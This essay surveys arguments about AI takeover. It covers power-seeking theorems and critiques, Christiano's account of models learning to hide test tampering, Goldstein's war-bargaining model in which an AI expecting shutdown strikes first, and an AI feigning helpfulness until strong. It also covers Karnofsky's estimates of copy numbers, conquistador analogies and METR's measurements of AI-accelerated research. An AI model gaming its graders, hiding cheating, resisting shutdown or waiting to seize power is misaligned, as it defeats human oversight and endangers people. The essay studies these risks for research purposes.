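Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We don't know its goal, so we draw the value of each outcome at random from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so the best plan avoids shutdown three times in four. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the best plan would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100, even if the AI had no fear of death.

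The theorem holds for any set of values, not only randomly drawn ones. There are 24 ways to assign four different values, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, to the four outcomes, and only 6 of them give shutdown the 10. Whenever shutdown is the best outcome, swapping its value with that of another outcome makes staying on best, so assignments that favour shutdown can never outnumber those that favour staying on. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" state and survival to thousands of others, so most goals favour survival, including goals unrelated to the usual score.

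An agent's power in a state can be defined roughly as the average, over possible goals, of the best result it could achieve from there. If the values of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an AI that is off has only one possible outcome and a power of 1/2, while one that can choose among three outcomes has a power of 3/4. The more powerful position isn't always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a case in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is best for only one goal in three and is a detour for the others.

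The theorem covers agents that choose optimally and can see the whole state of a finite world. Real models do neither, although Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. The theorem is also about shutdown, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Finally, the theorem counts every assignment of values equally, whereas developers choose what to reward and usually try to choose well. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

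In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) shows that the argument depends heavily on how outcomes are counted. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland contains five final outcomes and staying awake leads to three, the best plan enters Dreamland five times in eight. By this reasoning, developers could make AI safe just by adding dreams. One could reply that an intelligent AI would see that all the dreams are much alike, but then the number of outcomes doesn't determine what it will do, which undermines the original argument too.

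Thorstad raises a strong objection to using the theorem to predict how an AI will behave. The objection doesn't apply to the simpler observation that an AI with an unfinished task usually has some reason to keep running until it finishes.

### From useful to catastrophic

An agent can have a reason to seek power that is too weak to act on. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Thorstad adds that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI takeover requires an AI that finds power useful, pursues it, and cares so little about the consequences that it would disempower humanity to get it.

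Gallow asks what we can predict about a superintelligent AI if we know nothing about its goals. He imagines one called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she is more likely to choose some kinds of action than the 1 in *n* expected by chance when she has *n* options. He finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires unchanged, and towards actions that leave her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival as such, or towards acquiring technology or resources. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay her.

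But fetching milk is easy, and an AI working for years on a hard problem would have more use for resources and more reason to avoid interruption. Random desires are also as poor a model of a trained AI here as in the theorem. Gallow's result is therefore best read as a reply to the claim that catastrophe is the default even if we know nothing about the AI's goals. He concludes that the biases support that claim weakly at best, and that the question needs more empirical work.

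Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim has much predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. An AI clearly has less power when it is off than when it is on, but it is hard to say whether it has more power with a large budget and close supervision or with a small budget and no supervision, unless we know its goals.

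Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the argument a form that doesn't depend on random goals. In Thorstad's statement of it, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

1. it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that plan and act;
2. there will be strong incentives to build them;
3. it will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
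4. some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in ways that have a large impact;
5. this will grow until humanity is completely disempowered;
6. that will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad concentrates on the third and fourth premises, which rely on instrumental convergence. He accepts that AI will probably be misaligned to some degree. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But he thinks nobody has established that developers will build AI with goals so badly wrong that it would accept the end of human control.

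### What training selects for

One way to answer Thorstad is to look at how developers train AI instead of reasoning about all possible goals. Christiano did this in November 2026 in the first of his Hinton Lectures, a series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts. He began by asking how people could end up in conflict with programs they wrote to do what they wanted. According to the published introduction to the lectures, his answer is that training produces models whose goal is to get high scores.

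Two models that write software could have different goals, one to write programs that work and the other to pass the tests. They would behave alike until they were given a task where reward hacking, such as tampering with the tests, would go unnoticed. Training would then favour the second model. Developers can penalise the tampering they find, but a model can avoid the penalty either by being honest or by hiding the tampering better. Christiano reports that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

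A model that aims at its training score, or at something that went along with the score in training, such as the grader's approval, could have a systematic reason to come into conflict with people. The people who grade it can lower the score, and its developers can retrain it or switch it off. A sufficiently capable model might get high scores more reliably by controlling the grading than by doing the work, and anyone able to correct it would then be an obstacle. Christiano regards seeing people as obstacles as one of the main steps still missing when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

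The argument assumes that training an AI to score highly makes it pursue high scores, but training may not have that effect. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception to have fewer. The AI might instead learn a habit of writing careful programs, because careful programs also score well. A takeover also requires a long-term goal. A plan that took months to work would not help a model whose only goal was a high score on its current task. The argument is therefore stronger for AI that developers train on long projects, where planning far ahead raises the score.

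Thorstad doubts that training will go so badly wrong. The standard examples of AI learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Language models understand much more about what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

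That exchange shows that the model could recognise the misunderstanding, which makes Russell's accident less likely. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would pursue. A model has to understand what people want in order to hide its cheating from them, so better understanding doesn't remove the problem Christiano describes. Evidence on that problem has to come from what models do, including in laboratory tests where someone is about to replace them.

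Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models (summarised in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he doesn't think any single current approach is likely to be enough for superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will help find the solution during the intelligence explosion, when people would have the least time to check whether it works.

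### Why not make a deal?

Conflicting goals needn't lead to a fight. Countries and companies often have conflicting goals and usually settle, because fighting hurts both sides. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) asks whether people and AI could settle too, using a model that the political scientist James Fearon developed to explain why rational states sometimes go to war.

Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes what remains. If one side wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p* × (1 − *d*) to that side and (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) to the other. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both would do better to split the pot in half. Because war always destroys something, some peaceful split is better for both sides, provided they agree on the odds and can trust each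 other to keep the deal.

Goldstein expects problems with both conditions. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, war appears to be worth 0.56 to each, and no split can give both of them that much. People and AI could easily disagree in this way, because multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to who would win a conflict, there have been no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from, and each side may have reason to bluff. Goldstein adds that people who regard AI as a mere tool may see nothing to bargain with and put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent.

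Trust is a problem even if both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose that AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning now and will have a 90 per cent chance in a year, with a fifth of the pot destroyed in either case:

| | AI's chance of winning | Value of war to AI | Value of war to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| In a year | 90% | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The AI gains by waiting, but people have a reason to fight now. Suppose the pot renews every year, and a war decides who gets it from then on but destroys a fifth of each year's pot. Fighting now gives people an expected 0.64 of a pot a year, or 1.92 over three years. If they keep the peace, they get at most the whole pot in the first year. After that, the AI will accept no less than the 0.72 a year it could expect from war, which leaves people at most 0.28 a year, so peace is worth at most 1.56 to them over the three years.

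Both sides would be better off if the AI promised to take only 0.3 every year. But once it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would have no reason to keep the promise, and people know this in advance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It gives people a reason to shut the AI down while they still can, which Goldstein compares to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from acquiring weapons that would have shifted the balance of power. He points out that an AI expecting to be shut down may strike first.

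A compromise in which an AI accepts an off-switch runs into the same difficulty, because the AI would then be weaker in every later negotiation. Giving AI a right to improve itself would instead shift power toward the AI.

Goldstein also worries that a conflict would be hard to limit. In one of his examples, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war only 0.1, but either side does better to fight without limits if it expects the other to. Countries at war have sometimes kept to obvious limits, such as stopping at a coast or sparing civilians, because both sides had something to lose by crossing them. An AI may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return.

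Goldstein's model covers AI of roughly human-level power. It excludes AI that is vastly stronger, which might have no more reason to negotiate with people than people have to negotiate with ants. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources at stake, it would demand at least 98 per cent of them in any deal. The model also treats AI systems as one side with shared interests, although they might compete with one another or side with different groups of people. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they could gain from trade and would have more to lose from war.

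### Speed, waiting and early warning

A fast takeoff shortens the time people have to respond, and because of the commitment problem, it also gives both sides more reason to fight. If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 20 to 30 per cent in the first year and then stayed there, people could get up to 0.76 of the pot in each later year. Peace would then be worth up to 2.52 to them over the three years, well above the 1.92 they could expect from fighting. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational opponents may be able to bargain through gradual shifts in power, and he considers sudden shifts among the most dangerous.

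Even a gradual rise could leave people with very little if AI kept getting stronger. Each year they would have reason to accept a slightly worse deal, and they could lose control through a series of peaceful concessions.

If a misaligned AI waits until it is strong enough to win, people also lose a warning they might have relied on. An AI with a 20 per cent chance of defeating humanity now and a 90 per cent chance next year has good reason to be helpful in the meantime, especially if a hostile act would get it switched off. An AI that shared our goals would be helpful too, so good behaviour from a weak AI is poor evidence of how it would behave once it was strong, if it understands its situation well enough to wait. A misaligned AI would have to keep up the appearance for years in a slow takeoff, while people tested it and compared it with other models, but it might need to do so for only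 a few months in a fast one.

But an AI that waits may be replaced before it can benefit, since developers replace their models every few months. If a model expects its successor to have different goals, its own chance of success falls over time, even as AI in general becomes more powerful. It therefore has a reason to act early, while it is still weak and more likely to fail visibly. This would give people some warning, and it is a real weakness in the argument that an AI would wait until it was powerful enough to succeed. The objection is weaker if the model expects its successors to share its goals or can ensure that they do. Recursive self-improvement might let it do so, because the current model would be helping to train the next one.

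## Whether greater ability would be enough to win, in argument and in history

Goldstein's model takes each side's chance of winning as given. The argument's fourth claim is that AI's advantages would give it a high chance of winning. Writers usually discuss this in terms of decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets one actor dominate all others. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. According to the forum glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have let someone conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

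An AI could cause a catastrophe without such an advantage, for example by launching an attack that destroyed both civilisation and itself. A takeover requires more, because the AI has to be in control afterwards.

### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation that became MIRI, argued for weeks on a shared blog about whether one AI could get that far ahead. Both expected machine intelligence to transform the world quickly, and Hanson guessed that the economy would double once every week to month. They disagreed about where the growth would happen. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called his forecast a "local hard takeoff" and Hanson's a "nonlocal economic acceleration".

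In *True Sources of Disagreement* and the posts around it, Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on a few deep insights into how to learn, rather than on a large stock of knowledge. A small team might find those insights, and its AI could then improve itself far beyond everyone else's. He pointed out that human brains have much the same design as chimpanzee brains and only about four times the volume, yet humans are vastly more powerful. In his post on *hard takeoff*, he argued that self-improvement would probably either fizzle out or accelerate sharply, since gradual improvement would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. One reader objected that Yudkowsky's own growth equation allows any speed in between.

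Hanson replied that a mind is good at many tasks because it has many good parts, so there is no single place to improve it. Teams that improve one part, he argued, usually sell the improvement, and others build on it. To take over the world, one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. He later compared people who expect this to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging "an industry" and waving it about in the town square.

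Hanson also reasoned that, if there are about ten billion people, an AI would have to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person to defeat them all. Yudkowsky thought that correcting the obvious flaws in human thinking, such as the time scientists spend following false leads, would by itself make the mental part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that people can notice a flaw in something, such as a car bumper that is too heavy, without knowing how to make the thing itself.

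AI development since then has not matched either forecast well. Yudkowsky expected a good design to need little data and a small team, but the leading models have needed enormous amounts of data and compute, and several companies build them in similar ways. Hanson expected progress to come from accumulating many specialised parts, but a single training procedure now produces a model that can program, translate and do mathematics. An improvement to that procedure can help with many tasks at once, which weakens Hanson's objection. But rivals soon copy such improvements, as he predicted.

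They also disagreed about whether people would be safe if the gains did spread. Hanson thought AI systems would respect the legal system they inherited from us, because each would depend on it for its own protection. Yudkowsky expected that AI systems able to inspect one another's code would easily agree to exclude humans. History gives Yudkowsky's worry some support. Many legal systems have protected the property of the powerful while denying slaves or conquered peoples the same protection, and they didn't collapse as a result.

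### A lead of a few months

On public tests, the leading developers are now only months apart and have repeatedly overtaken one another. At today's pace of progress, this favours Hanson's view. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes a common view based on similar reasoning, in which growth will be spread among many projects, the leader will be only slightly stronger than the others, and coalitions will form to counterbalance it.

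But a fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability when progress speeds up. If ability on some measure doubles every four months, a developer with a four-month lead is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If an intelligence explosion cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make it sixteen times as capable. The rival would still be only four months behind, so the leader would have to use its advantage within that time.

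The lead in time could also grow. In a piece for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, used a simple model in which each project can publish its discoveries or keep them secret. Suppose the leader makes 20 discoveries a year and keeps them secret, while nine other projects make 10 each and publish them all. After a year the leader has 110 discoveries and the others have 90, although together they innovate more than four times as fast. The others would need nearly three months to make up the difference, and after three years they would need eight months. Kokotajlo used this kind of reasoning to suggest that one project could get between about four months and three years ahead.

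The model depends on the leader keeping its discoveries secret. If the other projects rediscovered or stole each idea within a year, the gap in the example would stop growing at 20 discoveries. In a podcast by Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo himself reports that security experts at major AI companies think the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated their systems already and could take anything it really wanted. Hanson pointed out that hoarding also costs the leader money, because it can't sell the ideas it keeps secret.

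Even a long lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want to start another world war. A misaligned AI might have fewer scruples, but it would still need time to turn its abilities into weapons or political control. Rivals who believed its lead was about to become decisive would also have a reason to attack first, which is Goldstein's commitment problem again.

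Yudkowsky told Hanson that his argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard-of. Today's leading developers sell access to their models and publish test results, so complete secrecy would be harder for them. However, a company can keep its best model to itself for some months.

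Competition protects people from domination by one AI but not necessarily from AI systems as a group. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slow takeoff as one in which political and economic competition, rather than any single agent, mostly determines the outcome. Kokotajlo doubts there would be very many competitors. He told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

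### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems would coordinate against us, and asked how many there could be.

His estimate rests on the large difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Karnofsky supposed that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy at human speed would take 10^14 calculations a second. Then

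> 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The compute used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the same chips.

To update Karnofsky's estimate, we can start with Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. If that rate continued for three and a half years after GPT-4, the largest runs now take about 4 × 10^27 calculations. We have to extrapolate because developers rarely publish the real figures. Using Karnofsky's figure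 for the compute needed to run each copy, that would be enough to run about 1.3 million copies for a year, roughly the number of active-duty US troops.

The compute needed to run each copy matters just as much. Suppose instead that a model uses 100 billion of its numbers for each word or part of a word, does two calculations with each number, and produces ten words or parts of words a second. One copy then needs 2 × 10^12 calculations a second, and the same training compute could run about 63 million copies for a year. Both results assume that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, which they often aren't.

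The calculation measures a year's worth of work, not how many copies could run at once. If training took three months, the same chips could do four times as much computation in a full year, enough to run about 5 million copies at once at the higher estimate of compute per copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of copies the industry could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, through more chips and more efficient use of them. At that rate, 1.3 million would become 300 million in less than two years.

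These would be copies of today's models, though, which can't do every remote job that a person can. Karnofsky's argument depends on AI that can, and on the copies working together. Readers asked why AI systems built by different companies for different purposes would share goals any more than people do. Karnofsky thought similar training might make AI systems more like one another than like us, but he didn't claim to know. Even identical copies could have conflicting goals if each wanted to maximise its own score, just as equally selfish people do.

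An obvious response to an AI revolt is to switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of AI systems, with human allies, could probably secure some computers that people couldn't easily shut down. He compares the danger to a revolution, in which the population mostly behaves itself until it has a chance to act together. But revolutionaries don't depend on their government for electricity every second, as AI systems would at first. The weakest step in his argument is the claim that they could end that dependence. Their numbers alone don't show that they could, and large populations have lost to very small armies.

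### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used such defeats to argue against the idea behind Hanson's ten-billion-fold estimate, which is that a conqueror has to be stronger than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in the capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. He then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out with heavy losses. He attacked again in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won.

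In 1532, Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca Empire with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and gave orders through him. After killing him, the Spaniards ruled through other Incas. One of these, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control Indian Ocean trade for Portugal by seizing the region's main ports, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his opponents had more cannons than he did. He took Goa and Malacca, but he secured Hormuz only in 1515, and his attack on Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, failed. Portugal never closed that route completely. Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513 is therefore too generous.

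Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can occasionally conquer a much larger society, even if the invaders know little about the place at first and fight among themselves. He thinks their main advantage besides technology was experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such people. If an AI had a comparable advantage in judgement, it wouldn't need miraculous weapons. Kokotajlo imagines a war between groups of people in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge.

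### Disease, allies and failures

Historians tend to give the conquerors less credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stresses disease, steel weapons and divisions among the native peoples, and rejects the story that a handful of exceptional men brought down empires.

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's cases is that disease explains the conquests. He replies that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had begun his conquest, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He is right about the timing in Mexico, and most of the enormous population loss there came after the conquest. Peru is a harder case for him, because many historians think an epidemic from Europe killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. An AI could exploit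 a similar crisis, but it might have to wait for one or cause one.

Local allies were even more important in Mexico. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The Tlaxcalans and others had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, so the conquest was also a local war in which one side used Spanish help. Much of what we know about it comes from the Spaniards. Gardiner says in *The Aztec Empire* that they presented their conquest as a just war and belittled the native people. Their accounts are therefore poor evidence that they won through superior cunning.

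The importance of allies can support either side of the argument about AI. A conqueror with allies needn't bring its own army, and today's world has plenty of rivalries for an AI to exploit. But the Tlaxcalans didn't know Spain would come to dominate the whole region, while people considering an alliance with an AI could have read decades of warnings about takeover. Some might ally with it anyway if they thought a rival would otherwise win.

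The conquistadors had some major failures, though Kokotajlo denies picking only their successes, arguing that they didn't have many failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile resisted Spanish rule for centuries. We can't estimate how often small forces win from cases chosen because a small force won.

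Much stronger powers have also lost wars. The United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan, although both could have destroyed far more than they did. Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars since 1800 between very unequal opponents in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). The weaker side won about three in ten of them, and more than half of those from 1950 onwards. These defeats are imperfect evidence about AI too. The stronger countries had limited aims, cared about casualties and world opinion, and could withdraw. None of this might be true of an AI fighting to avoid shutdown. It also might not need to govern a hostile population if it could run its own machines.

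In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading several histories hadn't changed his overall opinion. His cases refute the general rule that a conqueror must start with more power than its victims. But they can't be used to estimate the probability of an AI takeover, because AI differs from the conquistadors in some ways that would make takeover harder and others that would make it easier. The Aztecs had no way to inspect Cortés's plans or turn him off, but Cortés couldn't think thousands of times faster than they did or make a million copies of himself.

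People often choose a comparison based on what they already believe, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". He would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life, and says that Hanson's forecast would make it more like the invention of agriculture, but neither comparison is evidence for the forecast it is based on.

### Ability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that much of this debate confuses ability with power. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) defines power as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed for thousands of years, yet people have become far more powerful through technology and institutions, and using AI will make them more powerful still. An AI gains power only if it gets access to money, machines or people's trust, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to grant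 that access slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think people already perform close to the limit of what is possible in such tasks.

The distinction is a good one, but people have strong incentives to give capable AI access. In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies and armies give AI systems most of their power by putting them in important positions to make money or keep up with rivals. Human power would also offer less protection if it came to depend on misaligned AI, since an army wouldn't be stronger for having AI planners that all worked against it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people could keep important decisions for themselves and rely on simpler tools that don't pursue their own goals. That would work only if the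 tools were good enough to compete with AI agents.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across the board, would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt this will happen soon. Their objection therefore applies most clearly to the period before such AI exists, while people are still deciding how much of the world to connect it to.

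## Measurements of how fast AI is improving and speeding up its own development

How soon superintelligent AI might exist depends partly on how fast AI is improving. Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to progress over more than a few years, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly, and their scores on the harder test that follows can't be compared with the old ones. In March 2025, METR proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can do, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them.

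### Time horizons

METR timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and gave the same tasks to 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three tests because no existing one was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. The easiest tasks took a person a few seconds and the hardest about eight hours. METR then worked out how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2 failed every task that took people more than a minute, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

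A horizon of one hour means that the tasks take a person an hour, though the AI may finish them in a few minutes. The model also fails half of the tasks of that length, which is too often for most jobs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

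In the 2025 study, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The doubling time it gives depends heavily on where the measurement starts:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

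Starting the trend at a later date makes a recent change of pace easier to detect but leaves fewer models to measure. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, estimates growth of roughly tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Part of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, in which models practise on tasks. Developers could expand this stage very quickly while it used little of their compute, but they could not keep doing so once it used a large share.

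METR's estimates of the longest time horizons are unreliable because it has few tasks that long. Suppose a suite contained ten tasks of about 16 hours each, and a model's true success rate on them was 50 per cent. The model would complete between three and seven of them about nine times in ten, and three successes would give it a much shorter horizon than seven. The Decoder reports that the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise. In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress has sped up further with the strongest models of late 2026.

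### What the Epoch index adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the loop, avoids some of this difficulty by combining many tests. A statistical model estimates how hard each test is and how capable each AI is, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met but have opponents in common. Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones, without starting a new scale.

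On this index, steady exponential growth in time horizons appears as a roughly straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that keeps curving upwards means the doubling time keeps shrinking. The difference between a single change of slope and a continuing curve is very important for interpreting the evidence from Anthropic.

Neither measure captures intelligence in general. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that someone can check, while real work is often ambiguous and involves other people. Second Thoughts reports that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most purposes. The tests are even further from measuring the ability to overpower people. A model that completes a 12-hour programming task may or may not be able to keep a secret for a year, win over a suspicious official or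 outmanoeuvre an opponent who adapts.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of AI speeding up its own development covers a single company, Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data, and on 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. The team saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models itself. It also saw internal surveys and figures on training compute and headcount, and it interviewed about fifteen staff members.

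Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main publishable evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about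 equally well.

The estimate also dropped, to 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison.

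Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training runs ended between July and October. A company's staff can use a model to help build its successor as soon as they have it, so anyone who tracks only public releases sees this feedback loop late.

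### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had started to increase its training compute faster than before. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty.

If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without the additional help from AI. The help would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the pace rose to only 1.3 times its old level, the same share would mean that the help made progress about 1.2 times as fast.

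In interviews with METR, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed, and that METR thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

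METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, and found no significant ones. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information.

Readers can check very little of this for themselves. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the removed evidence was also open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

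### What Anthropic had said before

In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

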